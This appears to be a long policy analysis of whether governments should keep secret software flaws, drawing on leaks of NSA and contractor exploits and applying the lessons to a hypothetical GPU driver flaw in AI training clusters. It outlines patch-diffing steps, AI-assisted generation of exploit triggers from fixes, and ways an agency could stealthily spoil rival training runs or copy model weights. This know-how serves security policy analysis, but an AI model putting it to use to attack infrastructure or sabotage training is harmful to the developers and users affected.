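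In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction the NSA's hacking tools. On 8 January 2017 it posted a list of file names showing that it had EternalBlue and related exploits. The NSA warned Microsoft early that year, though neither has given the date. Microsoft cancelled its February update and released a fix on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. The WannaCry ransomware used it on 12 May and the NotPetya malware on 27 June.

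Windows users therefore had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry. The attack still hit more than 300,000 computers, many of which lacked the update, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. Their owners had no special reason to hurry, because neither Microsoft nor the NSA had told the public that someone had stolen a working exploit for the flaw. Microsoft's bulletin also did not credit anyone with reporting it. NotPetya could reach machines that had the fix, because it collected passwords from one infected computer and used them to log in to others.

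Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) put the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya at billions of dollars each, while the security company Check Point put WannaCry's at hundreds of millions. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. By their account, two hostile governments had used a flaw that the NSA had kept for itself.

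Fortune (2017) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Unlike a missile, though, an exploit can be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place. Schneier (2017), in *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, dated the theft to 2012 or 2013 from the documents' timestamps and the tools' limited support for Windows 8. If he is right, someone outside the NSA may have had EternalBlue for about four years before Microsoft fixed it.

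The public still does not know how the files got out. In *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?*, Schneier (2017) thought the first batch came from a server the NSA used outside its own network, and later batches from inside the agency. One suspect was Hal Martin, an NSA contractor. The agency learned of its loss because the Shadow Brokers wanted attention. A foreign intelligence service that stole the GPU driver exploit would probably say nothing, and the review board could go on renewing permission to keep a flaw that was no longer secret.

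### The insider at Trenchant

Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, rose to become general manager of Trenchant. This division of the American defence company L3Harris finds flaws and sells exploits to the United States and its closest allies. Over three years he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. Court documents and the reporting in Zetter, in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, give this sequence:

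- **April 2022.** Under the name John Taylor, Williams contacts the broker, which the Treasury later identified as Operation Zero. His first contract is for about $240,000.
- **December 2023.** He signs a contract worth $2 million for a single tool.
- **October 2024.** Trenchant learns that a foreign broker has part of one of its products. Williams becomes general manager the same month and oversees the company's inquiry.
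- **June 2025.** He sells another exploit for $500,000, knowing that the FBI is investigating.
- **August 2025.** FBI agents confront him with their evidence, and he confesses.
- **October 2025.** He pleads guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets.
- **February 2026.** A federal judge sentences him to 87 months in prison, and the Treasury imposes sanctions on Operation Zero.

The court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, well below the $35 million that prosecutors had sought.

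Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied the code to a portable drive at the Washington and Sydney offices, then moved it to his own computer. The company's inquiry found no break-in, only that a former employee had connected an isolated device to the internet. Zetter recounts in *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay* that the company dismissed one of Williams's subordinates, who said he had stolen nothing. Isolating the network had kept outsiders away from the code but gave little protection against a senior manager who was allowed to use it.

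The exploits' first buyer, Operation Zero, resold stolen tools to at least one other unauthorised user, according to a Treasury statement quoted by MeriTalk. Williams also noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. In the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, prosecutors said that foreign attackers had probably used the exploits against "numerous unsuspecting victims", but named no victims. Williams's lawyer argued that he had sold only the products he thought least likely to cause harm.

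The court records do not name the products the exploits targeted, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone warned the vendors or whether the exploits still work.

The case matters for any agency that buys or shares exploits. DeSombre Bernsen cites Google's finding that companies selling to governments accounted for around half of the zero-days it detected in use in 2023 and 2024. If a contractor supplied the GPU driver exploit, keeping it secret would depend on the contractor's staff as well as the agency's. Suppose five organisations hold the exploit, including the contractor and some allied services, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of losing it in a year. The chance that at least one loses it that year is 4.9 per cent.

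### Exploits that targets copied

Using an exploit means sending it to somebody else's computer, where the owner may detect and copy it. Two Chinese groups appear to have obtained NSA exploits this way. Researchers who studied these cases use the name Equation Group for what is widely believed to be the NSA's hacking unit.

Symantec's *Buckeye*, published in 2019, reports that a group of that name attacked a target in Hong Kong with an Equation Group tool on 31 March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. It used two flaws together. One, CVE-2017-0143, let it corrupt a computer's memory, and the NSA's own exploits used the same flaw. An attacker also has to learn how the memory is laid out to control the result. The NSA's exploits used other flaws for this, but Buckeye used its own zero-day, which Microsoft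 did not fix until March 2019.

Symantec could not establish how Buckeye got the tools. It found it most plausible that the group had recorded an Equation Group attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. It thought it less likely that they came from a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider. Buckeye never used the NSA's software for managing its exploits, which suggests that the group had only a few of the agency's tools. Its copy of DoublePulsar, an NSA program for keeping access to a machine, supported newer versions of Windows than the copy the Shadow Brokers released, so it probably came from a different source.

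Buckeye had CVE-2017-0143 for almost a year before Microsoft fixed it. Symantec saw no attacks on American targets, according to CBS News, but one target was in Belgium, an American ally, and a later attack with the same tool hit an organisation in Luxembourg. Aitel and Tait had warned that a target could search its traffic records for signs of past intrusions. A target skilled enough to rebuild the exploit from those records can also use it to attack others.

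The other case is more like the GPU driver flaw. EpMe, an Equation Group exploit, used a local flaw in Windows and also gave full control of the machine. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2017-0005, in March 2017 after Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, detected an exploit for it. Microsoft attributed that exploit to the Chinese group APT31, which seemed to have found the flaw on its own.

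Itkin and Cohen (2021) showed in *The Story of Jian* that an APT31 exploit, which they named Jian, was a copy of the NSA's EpMe. Both exploits arranged their false data identically in memory and shared arbitrary details unrelated to the flaw, such as a meaningless pair of Asian characters. Jian also had code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. EpMe included that code because it shared a module with another exploit that did work on Windows 2000. APT31 had apparently copied the code without understanding why it was there.

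The oldest part of Jian dates from 27 October 2014, so APT31 had the exploit for more than two years before the fix. Itkin and Cohen concluded that APT31 had obtained the actual program files, in 32-bit and 64-bit versions. It could have captured them during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, captured them on another network it was also watching, or stolen them from the NSA's own systems. Lockheed Martin's part in the discovery may mean that there was an American victim, but does not prove it.

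Researchers who count how often two parties independently find the same flaw may be including some copies. Until 2021, they would probably have counted Jian as an independent discovery.

### The iPhone toolkit of 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna*, published on 3 March 2026, describes a toolkit of 23 iPhone exploits that Google saw three groups use in turn during 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company used parts of it against selected targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the whole toolkit on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not say how the toolkit had passed between them, but suspected a market in "second hand" exploits.

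The exploits worked only on older versions of the iPhone's software. Apple fixed the flaw behind the first exploit in January 2024, about 13 months before Google caught the exploit in use. The flaw was by then an n-day, and the victims were people who had not updated their phones. The attacks continued after details of the exploits were published in March. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) found that between May and November one advertising operation had used more than 480 web domains to spread exploits from Coruna and other toolkits, with targets in over 47 countries. People with out-of-date iPhones could be attacked just by opening the page behind an advertisement.

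Evidence that Coruna came from the American government is substantial but incomplete:

- Google does not name a country. It does say that native English speakers wrote the comments in the code.
- Rocky Cole of iVerify, a mobile security company, called the exploits "very likely" American government tools because of their resemblance to others that researchers had attributed to the United States.
- Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of the toolkit. Both spoke anonymously.
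- Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, concluded from the code that the same author wrote the kernel exploits in Coruna and in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against its own staff that it exposed in 2023. Russia's security service blamed that campaign on the United States, but Kaspersky's analysis does not identify the author.

Schneier (2026), in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked*, wrote that TechCrunch had reported the toolkit was "definitely" American. But Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), writing for TechCrunch in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, said only that L3Harris had "likely" designed the tools. The strongest evidence comes from the anonymous employees, who claimed direct knowledge of the company's iPhone tools, but no government or court has confirmed their accounts. An American origin is therefore probable, and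 the best-supported version of the claim is that an American contractor built some of the toolkit.

The suggestion that Williams sold Coruna is weaker. He worked for the right company, and his sales began early enough, but the public court records do not show what he sold. Coruna's first known user was a surveillance company's customer, so a licensed buyer or reseller could have put it into circulation through an ordinary sale.

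### Why nobody can calculate a rate

These cases show that secret flaws get out, but not how often. Calculating a yearly rate would require knowing how many flaws governments held and for how long, including the ones that stayed secret. Nobody publishes those figures, and a flaw that an agency kept secret for ten years leaves no public trace.

The record of losses is also incomplete, and quiet losses are the most likely to be missing. The public heard about EternalBlue because the thieves advertised it, and about Coruna because criminals used it carelessly on a large scale. Buckeye was quieter, and more than three years passed before Symantec reported what it had done. An intelligence service that copied an exploit and used it on five well-chosen targets might never appear in the record. Counting known cases could therefore greatly understate losses of the exploits most useful in espionage.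 On the other hand, the American government may have successfully protected hundreds of other exploits, in which case a list of famous failures makes its security look worse than it is.

Even without a known rate of theft, it is clear that thefts tend to take many secrets at once. The Shadow Brokers had a large collection, and Williams sold eight components. As an invented example, suppose an agency keeps 20 flaws in one store, and each year there is a 3 per cent chance that someone copies them all. The agency would lose nothing in most years, but a single theft would expose all 20 flaws, possibly before any vendor knew of them.

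Adding the GPU driver flaw to that store would hardly change the chance of a theft, but it would make a theft more damaging. A board that considers each flaw separately would see only the 3 per cent risk to the driver flaw and miss that developers at home might have to defend themselves against 20 other new exploits in the same week.

### What carries over to AI components

Using an exploit against a leading AI developer would risk exposing it, because the developer has the staff and computers to study what it catches. Kaspersky discovered Operation Triangulation by monitoring traffic on its own office Wi-Fi, then identified the four zero-days the attack used. A developer that kept similar records of traffic on its training cluster could do the same, and could use its own AI models to work out what a captured program did. The GPU driver exploit has to run on the server itself, so the developer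 might recover the whole program, as APT31 seems to have done with EpMe.

An agency can make an exploit harder to copy by encrypting it, but the protection is limited because the program has to decrypt itself to run. Jian needed a password, which Itkin and Cohen obtained. Coruna's designers encrypted many of its parts separately, but one of its later users put a test version online with the exploits and their internal names readable.

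If the rival did capture the GPU driver exploit, it could report the flaw to NVIDIA, as Kaspersky reported its findings to Apple, and American developers would then get the fix too. But if the flaw was in the open kernel modules, the rival's engineers could fix their own copy of the source code and tell nobody. The rival's government could then use the exploit against American developers while its own developers were protected, and the agency might notice only that its access had stopped working. Buckeye and APT31 did not have this option because Windows is closed source, so they could not simply correct the code and rebuild it.

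The risk of capture grows with use. An agency that spies through the driver flaw every week gives the rival many chances to record it, while one that saves the flaw for sabotage gives the rival almost none. Both agencies face the same danger from a thief or a disloyal employee, but the one saving the flaw has to guard the secret for longer.

The victims of a leak would also differ from those of WannaCry, which struck hundreds of thousands of ordinary computers and displayed a ransom demand. Only a small number of organisations train leading AI models, and someone who used a leaked driver exploit to copy model weights would want to remain unnoticed. The damage could be very large but too well hidden to appear in a list like the one above. Criminals, who would be easier to spot, have already shown that they want GPU servers by taking over exposed Ray clusters.

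A small group of professional operators ought to install security fixes faster than the office workers and hospitals that WannaCry caught, because a large cluster usually runs the same software on every server and one team can update thousands of them. There seem to be no public figures on how quickly such teams install fixes. But Schneier (2026) points out that large organisations take longer than others to install updates, because they have to test whether a change will break something. A laboratory that updated its drivers only between training runs of two or three months could easily have taken longer than the 59 days that Windows users had to install the fix before WannaCry.

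It might not have 59 days, because that count began when Microsoft released its fix, and the Shadow Brokers happened to wait another month before publishing EternalBlue. NVIDIA also took 59 days just to publish its bulletin on the container escape that Wiz demonstrated in Berlin. If a thief published the GPU driver exploit on the day the agency discovered the theft, even a careful laboratory would have no fix to install until NVIDIA wrote one.

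## Protecting one's own developers without full disclosure

A laboratory would be in less danger if it had blocked the driver flaw before anyone stole the exploit. An agency that wants to keep the flaw could try to arrange this through partial disclosure, which means giving only selected parties a warning, a workaround or a fix. The charter allows four such options. Agencies can give certain organisations protective advice without revealing the flaw, tell American and allied government bodies about it at a classified level, limit how the government uses it, or inform the vendor indirectly.

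How much each option helps depends on whether the change has to be made in the public code of an open-source framework, in a closed driver or firmware that only the vendor can repair, or in the developer's own network and settings. The judgements in the table are extrapolations, because no government is known to have used these options for an AI component.

| Option | Open-source framework | Closed driver or firmware | Developer's own network and settings |
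|---|---|---|---|
| Advice that does not name the flaw | Developers can avoid the risky feature, but the advice shows a rival where to look. | Developers can restrict who runs programs on the server. The error remains. | Developers can act alone, and the advice can pass for routine guidance. |
| Classified warning to governments | Government laboratories can repair their own copies of the code. | They can isolate their servers but cannot repair the code. | They can act. Companies learn nothing unless officials brief them. |
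| Limits on use | Targets get fewer chances to capture the exploit. Developers stay exposed. | The same | The same, unless developers have already isolated their systems |
| Indirect notice to the vendor | Maintainers publish a fix that the rival can read and install. | The vendor sends a fix to every customer, including the rival. | The vendor can change a default setting, which everyone can see. |

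Limits on use protect domestic developers the least. An agency could forbid contractors to hold the driver exploit, or use it only on machines where nobody seems to be recording traffic. That would make it harder for a target to copy the exploit, as Buckeye and APT31 apparently did with NSA exploits, but it wouldn't stop a foreign team that found the flaw independently.

Indirect notice protects developers properly, but the flaw is then no longer secret. The agency might pass the driver flaw to an independent researcher, who would report it to NVIDIA as her own discovery. This would hide the government's interest in the flaw, which could matter if the agency had learned of it by watching a foreign intelligence service.

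### Changes inside a developer's own network

Developers could block many attacks through the GPU driver flaw without a new driver. They could refuse to run outside programs on the servers that hold model weights, and put those servers on a separate network. A cloud company could give each customer a virtual machine with its own copy of the driver. An intruder who exploited the driver would then control only that virtual machine.

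The agency could include this advice in ordinary guidance on securing AI clusters. A rival who read it would learn little, because security engineers recommend such measures anyway and DeepSeek already isolates its practice environments in a similar way.

Getting anyone to act on the advice is harder. Isolation costs money and makes it harder to divide a GPU among several users, and an engineer who doesn't know about the flaw may put the work off. If the agency explains the reason, it has to trust at least a security chief and the people who run the servers at each developer, any of whom might talk or be working for a foreign intelligence service. Some changes are also visible from outside. A cloud company's customers would notice if it stopped running different customers' containers on the same machine, and some of those customers may be Chinese companies.

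A government could avoid giving reasons by making isolation a condition of federal contracts. Developers would follow the rule without knowing about the flaw, and isolation would also help against flaws the agency had not found. But the rule could take a year or more to introduce, and an intruder with an engineer's stolen password could still use the driver flaw from inside the isolated network.

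### What a fix gives away

If the protection has to come from new code, the rival can study that code. Patch diffing follows roughly the same steps for any software:

1. The attacker obtains the versions from just before and just after the fix.
2. A program lists the functions that differ. If the software is closed, the attacker first has to turn the machine code back into something readable.
3. The attacker sets aside harmless changes and looks for signs of a repair, such as a new check on the length of some data.
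4. The attacker works out what input would have caused trouble in the old version, where that check is missing.
5. The attacker writes a program that triggers the error, then usually spends much longer making it reliable.

With an open framework such as PyTorch, the first two steps take minutes. The maintainers and anyone who reviews their code must know about the flaw, and anyone else can read the fix as soon as the maintainers publish it. Publishing a fix can upset a confidential plan, as happened with the Meltdown flaw in Intel's processors. The companies involved had agreed to announce the flaw on 9 January 2018, but Linux developers had to make a large and unusual change to the kernel in public before then. Outsiders guessed roughly what the change was for, and the companies announced the flaw six days early.

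AI has made the later steps cheaper. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that has an AI model read a fix and write a program meant to trigger the old error. If the program fails, the system uses what went wrong to rewrite its instructions to the model, then tries again. The average cost per flaw ranged from about 3 to 25 cents, depending on the model and settings. At the higher price, an attacker could try all 98 of the display driver flaws that NVIDIA disclosed in September for about $24. The true cost would probably be much higher, because exploits for a driver need the right hardware and are easy to get slightly wrong. A program that triggers an error would also need more work to become an exploit that an intelligence service could rely on.

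The same study found that for 97.1 per cent of the flaws in its dataset, the fix came before public disclosure, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. A government could try to use this gap by asking a framework's maintainers to repair a flaw without comment, but a silent fix could leave domestic developers more exposed than an announced one. An attacker who watched the project's code could find the repair during the gap, while most users would have no reason to hurry to install it.

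NVIDIA could be more discreet about a flaw in its closed firmware. Only its own engineers would need to know, the fix could ship among dozens of others, and the bulletin could describe it in a vague sentence. If the GPU driver flaw were in the open kernel modules, anyone could read the change. The rival would get the fixed version in either case, and China's government might get the details before the release under its 48-hour reporting rule.

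NVIDIA could send the repaired driver only to customers in friendly countries, but that plan probably wouldn't last. Cloud companies would install the repaired driver on machines that strangers can rent, and a Chinese customer who compared it with the unrepaired one would find the flaw. Chinese regulators would then have proof that NVIDIA had knowingly left Chinese customers exposed.

### How quickly operators can install a fix

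A fix protects only the machines that have it, and large organisations often take weeks to install one. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches covered flaws in firewalls and similar equipment that attackers were already exploiting. Organisations took a median of 32 days to fix these flaws and fully fixed only about 54 per cent of them, though AI laboratories may do better.

When attackers build exploits faster, machines are exposed for longer, even if operators patch as quickly as before. Suppose operators install a driver update at a steady pace over 60 days. If attackers need 22 days to build an exploit, the median for BUSBY's developers, the average machine is exposed for 12 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the average rises to 28 days.

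Hurrying is risky for operators because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) expects that changing encryption in a rush would cost far more than a planned change and might take important systems down. He cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause.

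A laboratory can reduce this risk by installing a new driver on a few servers first and watching them for a day or two. Testing an urgent update in the middle of a training run is much harder, since a subtle numerical error might not show for weeks. The laboratory would then have to choose between risking theft and risking damage to its own model, and a vague government warning would not help it judge the risk of theft.

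### A head start for selected firms

Early access lets some organisations start installing a fix before everyone else. In the 60-day model, domestic laboratories that received the driver fix 14 days before its public release would cut their average exposure to a two-day exploit from 28 days to 16. The gain depends on nobody passing the fix to an attacker during those 14 days.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the largest such effort of 2026, gave its partners early use of the Mythos model rather than finished fixes. The partners could keep their findings confidential while they worked, but any repair they released went to all their users. The programme therefore gave maintainers a lead over attackers without giving American AI developers a lasting one over Chinese developers who used the same products.

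Glasswing also shows that an arrangement can be announced publicly and still remain confidential. Everyone knew that the partners were searching widely used software, but a rival could learn almost nothing from that about any particular flaw. Confidentiality is also easier to keep when it has an end point. A maintainer who finds a flaw has to keep it quiet until the fix is ready, which may take a few weeks, while an engineer warned by an agency about the driver flaw might have to keep quiet for years.

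Companies may not warn the people a government would want warned. Before Meltdown became public, Intel warned some of its large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but did not tell the American government's computer emergency team. The choice made commercial sense because those customers had many machines to protect. If an agency asked NVIDIA to warn its most important customers about the driver flaw, the agency would have to say which ones, and the list would reveal that it wanted something more than a normal repair.

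### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government promptly and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". They did not disclose the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

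This case differs from the GPU driver flaw. There is no public evidence that the government is using the weaknesses or plans to, and the public does not know whether the review board considered them. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no vendor can fix them. Users have to move to other algorithms, which NIST, the American standards agency, has already published to protect against future quantum computers. AI developers depend on cryptography as much as anyone, to protect connections to their clusters and to check that a new driver came from NVIDIA.

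Anthropic withheld the details only of the cryptographic weaknesses that affected algorithms in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a new signature scheme called HAWK and another on a weakened form of the AES cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. In November, Anthropic showed a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

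The secret was soon known outside the two companies and the NSA. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told reporters that the agency learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and that it was a big deal (post reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Soghoian understands that the others who know are sworn to secrecy and anyone who speaks risks losing access to further information.

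#### What outsiders worked out

On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new algorithms. Its guidance listed methods to look for and replace but did not describe any of them as broken. The same day, Valsorda (2026) tried to identify the weakness from that list in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. The list included elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption keys and signatures, other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so it covered the smaller 256-bit curves on which much of the internet relies. The NSA still accepted RSA, an older method, as a stopgap. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

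Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident about what the same list implied. Earlier NSA guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with long keys, so the list might have looked much the same without any new attack. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, first drew an inference like Valsorda's, then added that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken. By "broken" he meant weaker than expected, as cryptographers use the word, and he did not know the details.

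Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed any of this. If Schneier's source is right, outsiders identified the target within about a day of the first official warning, partly from the protective advice and partly because someone talked. A rival would still have to find the attack, but could concentrate its best models on one family of curves. Similarly, if the flaw were in a driver, a sudden recommendation to isolate every server with an NVIDIA driver would direct a foreign intelligence service to one component of the AI stack.

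The vague warning also confused people it was meant to protect. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while the prices of bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) reports that Prince urged people not to ignore the problem, then retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines.

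Despite the confusion, defenders could act without learning the secret, because the new algorithms should protect them whichever old one is weak. According to Whitehouse, about 70 per cent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and many people will get it through automatic updates. But a laboratory cannot switch to a different GPU driver for its NVIDIA chips, so isolation would be the only protection the agency could offer it until NVIDIA knew about the flaw.

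#### How long the secret can last

The American government has also tried to slow the search for more weaknesses. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's pause began in October. The NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first, but Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

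Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Schneier thought OpenAI's instruction to its researchers would help for a few months, until open-source models caught up. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones.

If so, a Chinese laboratory could find the same weaknesses in early 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of that year, and to move the critical ones sooner. Most governments will take much longer. A presidential order of June 2026 gave American agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 for digital signatures. The secret would therefore have to be kept for years to protect everyone, and a 90-day lead would protect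 only organisations that were already well advanced in the move.

Keeping the pause also has a drawback for defenders. Cryptographers gain confidence in a system by trying to break it, as the companies noted in their own statement. A pause at American laboratories leaves that work to others, including rivals who may not report what they find. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

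### Allied developers and security clearances

The cryptography case shows that a confidential warning can reach allies unevenly. The NCSC received the classified details, but Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms to reporters and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for its highest-priority systems, while the NSA urged its own audience to speed up immediately. The eight companies that publicly backed the American guidance on 2 December were all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

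When one intelligence agency shares a secret with another, the supplier usually decides who else may receive it. If the NSA told GCHQ about the GPU driver flaw, the NCSC might need American permission to warn a company. Britain is unusually well placed to learn of such flaws because it belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing arrangement it has with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. France, Germany, Japan and South Korea also have AI developers, but would depend on separate agreements.

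| Developer | How a quiet warning might reach it | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Large American laboratory | Officials brief employees who have clearances. | Engineers without clearances would have to make changes without knowing why. |
| American start-up that rents GPUs | Its cloud company isolates the servers. | It may have no cleared staff and never learn of the danger. |
| Google DeepMind in London | The NCSC or its American parent company warns it. | Either route may need American permission. |
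| Mistral in Paris | The French government warns it, if Washington has told France. | France is outside the Five Eyes. |
| University with a shared GPU cluster | It reads public guidance. | Many people can run programs there, so the driver flaw is unusually dangerous. |

Clearances also divide the staff of a single company, because the American government normally gives them only to citizens and leading AI companies employ researchers from all over the world. Reuters reported that, under the NSA's proposals, companies might have to seek exemptions or limit important work to American staff. One of its sources said some foreign cryptographers could even have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

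The same thing could happen with the driver flaw. Suppose the best person to isolate a laboratory's cluster is a Canadian engineer without an American clearance. Her manager could tell her what to change but not what the changes were meant to stop, so she could not check whether they worked or suggest a better method. If she found the flaw herself while doing the work, she would probably report it to NVIDIA, as she should.

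Allied governments might also resent being left out. If French officials learned that American laboratories had protected themselves months before anyone warned Mistral, they would have less reason to tell Washington about the next flaw French researchers found. The United States could lose warnings worth more to its developers than the driver flaw was to the agency.

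## When the value of a kept flaw exceeds the exposure

The driver flaw is worth keeping only if it would let the agency do something valuable in the rival's cluster that the agency could not do more easily another way. No public case involves an AI cluster, so the evidence comes from sabotage of other targets, arguments about how AI projects would respond to sabotage, and formal models that were not developed for AI.

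### What access to a cluster could achieve

Spying is the easier benefit to get. An agency that can read a rival's training code and test results learns something every day, and the information stays useful for a while after access ends. That information might also prevent mistakes. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a state with a poor view of its rival's work could miss a dangerous advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead states to attack too early, but they attribute that danger to the race itself, not to their proposal.

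David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that developers cannot reliably predict what their own models will be able to do, and that a model's abilities can grow after training. Even with good access, an agency reading the same test results would share the developers' uncertainty. If it copied the weights, it could at least run its own tests.

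Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could sabotage a rival by degrading its training runs or making its GPUs fail more often. The GPU driver flaw would suit either purpose.

Abecassis doubts that such attacks would do more than slow a project down. Developers monitor a model's performance during training and can go back to the last good version. Suppose the agency starts corrupting a 75-day training run on day 40. If the engineers notice on day 50, they return to the copy from day 40 and lose ten days, plus the time they spend investigating. If they notice only at the end, they lose 35 days. To cause the longer delay, the agency needs a change subtle enough to escape notice for five weeks but harmful enough to make the finished model useless. The engineers would then look for the cause and might find the exploit, so the agency could not count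 on using it twice.

Damaging the hardware has similar limits. A rival may spread its work over different types of equipment run by different organisations, and staff who notice an attack can switch off the power. In the war games Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed the projects but did not stop them. He had not seen even physical strikes halt AI development in any game, though he admits the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a developer can move training to another site and rebuild a damaged one. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that better algorithms and distributed training will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary, which would make any single cluster less important.

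Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage can hold back dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a system of restraint that they can verify. A delay of 10 or even 35 days would contribute little to that, so an agency would have to repeat the sabotage many times, probably with a new flaw each time.

### What Stuxnet bought

Stuxnet is the best-studied case of sabotage through secret flaws. It infected the control system of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) reports that Stuxnet used four zero-days and went undetected for 17 months. It damaged some centrifuges by speeding them up in short bursts while the control panel showed nothing unusual.

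Ralph Langner, a control-systems expert who analysed the malware, estimated that disguising the attack took well over half of the development cost, in a passage that Schneier on Security reproduced in *More on Stuxnet* (2013). An agency that wanted a spoiled training run to look like an ordinary research failure would face a similar expense, and the driver flaw would account for only a small part of it.

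Estimates of Stuxnet's effect depend on the measure used. Axelrod and Iliev say it disabled 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges, while Abecassis says it affected 11 per cent. A thousand is 11 per cent of roughly 9,000, so the two figures probably use different totals. Axelrod and Iliev estimate the delay at about six months, although Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months.

Stuxnet appears less effective when measured by the plant's output. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* judged in December 2010 that Stuxnet had failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge, but might have succeeded for a while if its purpose was more limited. In a later report, quoted by the Iran Times, the institute said Iran had shut down many groups of centrifuges for months after the attack. It concluded that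 Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

That stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint. It might have grown faster without Stuxnet, so the growth does not prove that Stuxnet had no effect. Barzashka (2013) went further than most critics in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*. She found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and thought that the 2009 version might have benefited Iran on balance.

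A six-month delay could be worth more in AI than it was at Natanz, since the leading American and Chinese developers may be only months apart. But it would be harder to achieve, because a developer can reload a saved copy of its model, whereas Iran had to replace broken machines. A developer might also lose one training run and still release its next model on time if other teams kept working, just as Iran's uranium stockpile kept growing while centrifuges stood idle.

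American cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme were also disappointing. The Cato Institute says they targeted command, telemetry and guidance systems but failed to halt its development. It credits them with demonstrating American capabilities without causing an escalation, which would be of some use to a government that wanted its threats believed.

### Other ways in

When valuing a kept flaw, an agency should count only what the flaw adds to its other methods. The table gives judgements of this added value because no public case allows a direct comparison.

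| Aim | How long the effect lasts | Other ways to achieve it | What the driver flaw adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read experimental results | The information is useful for perhaps a few months. | A researcher's stolen password, or an insider | Little, unless the results stay on isolated servers |
| Copy the weights | The copy is permanent, but newer models overtake it. | An administrator's password, or an insider | A way around controls on the servers that hold them |
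| Spoil a training run | Days or weeks, until engineers return to a good copy | An insider who can change the code, or poisoned data on the web | Control of the machine beneath the training software |
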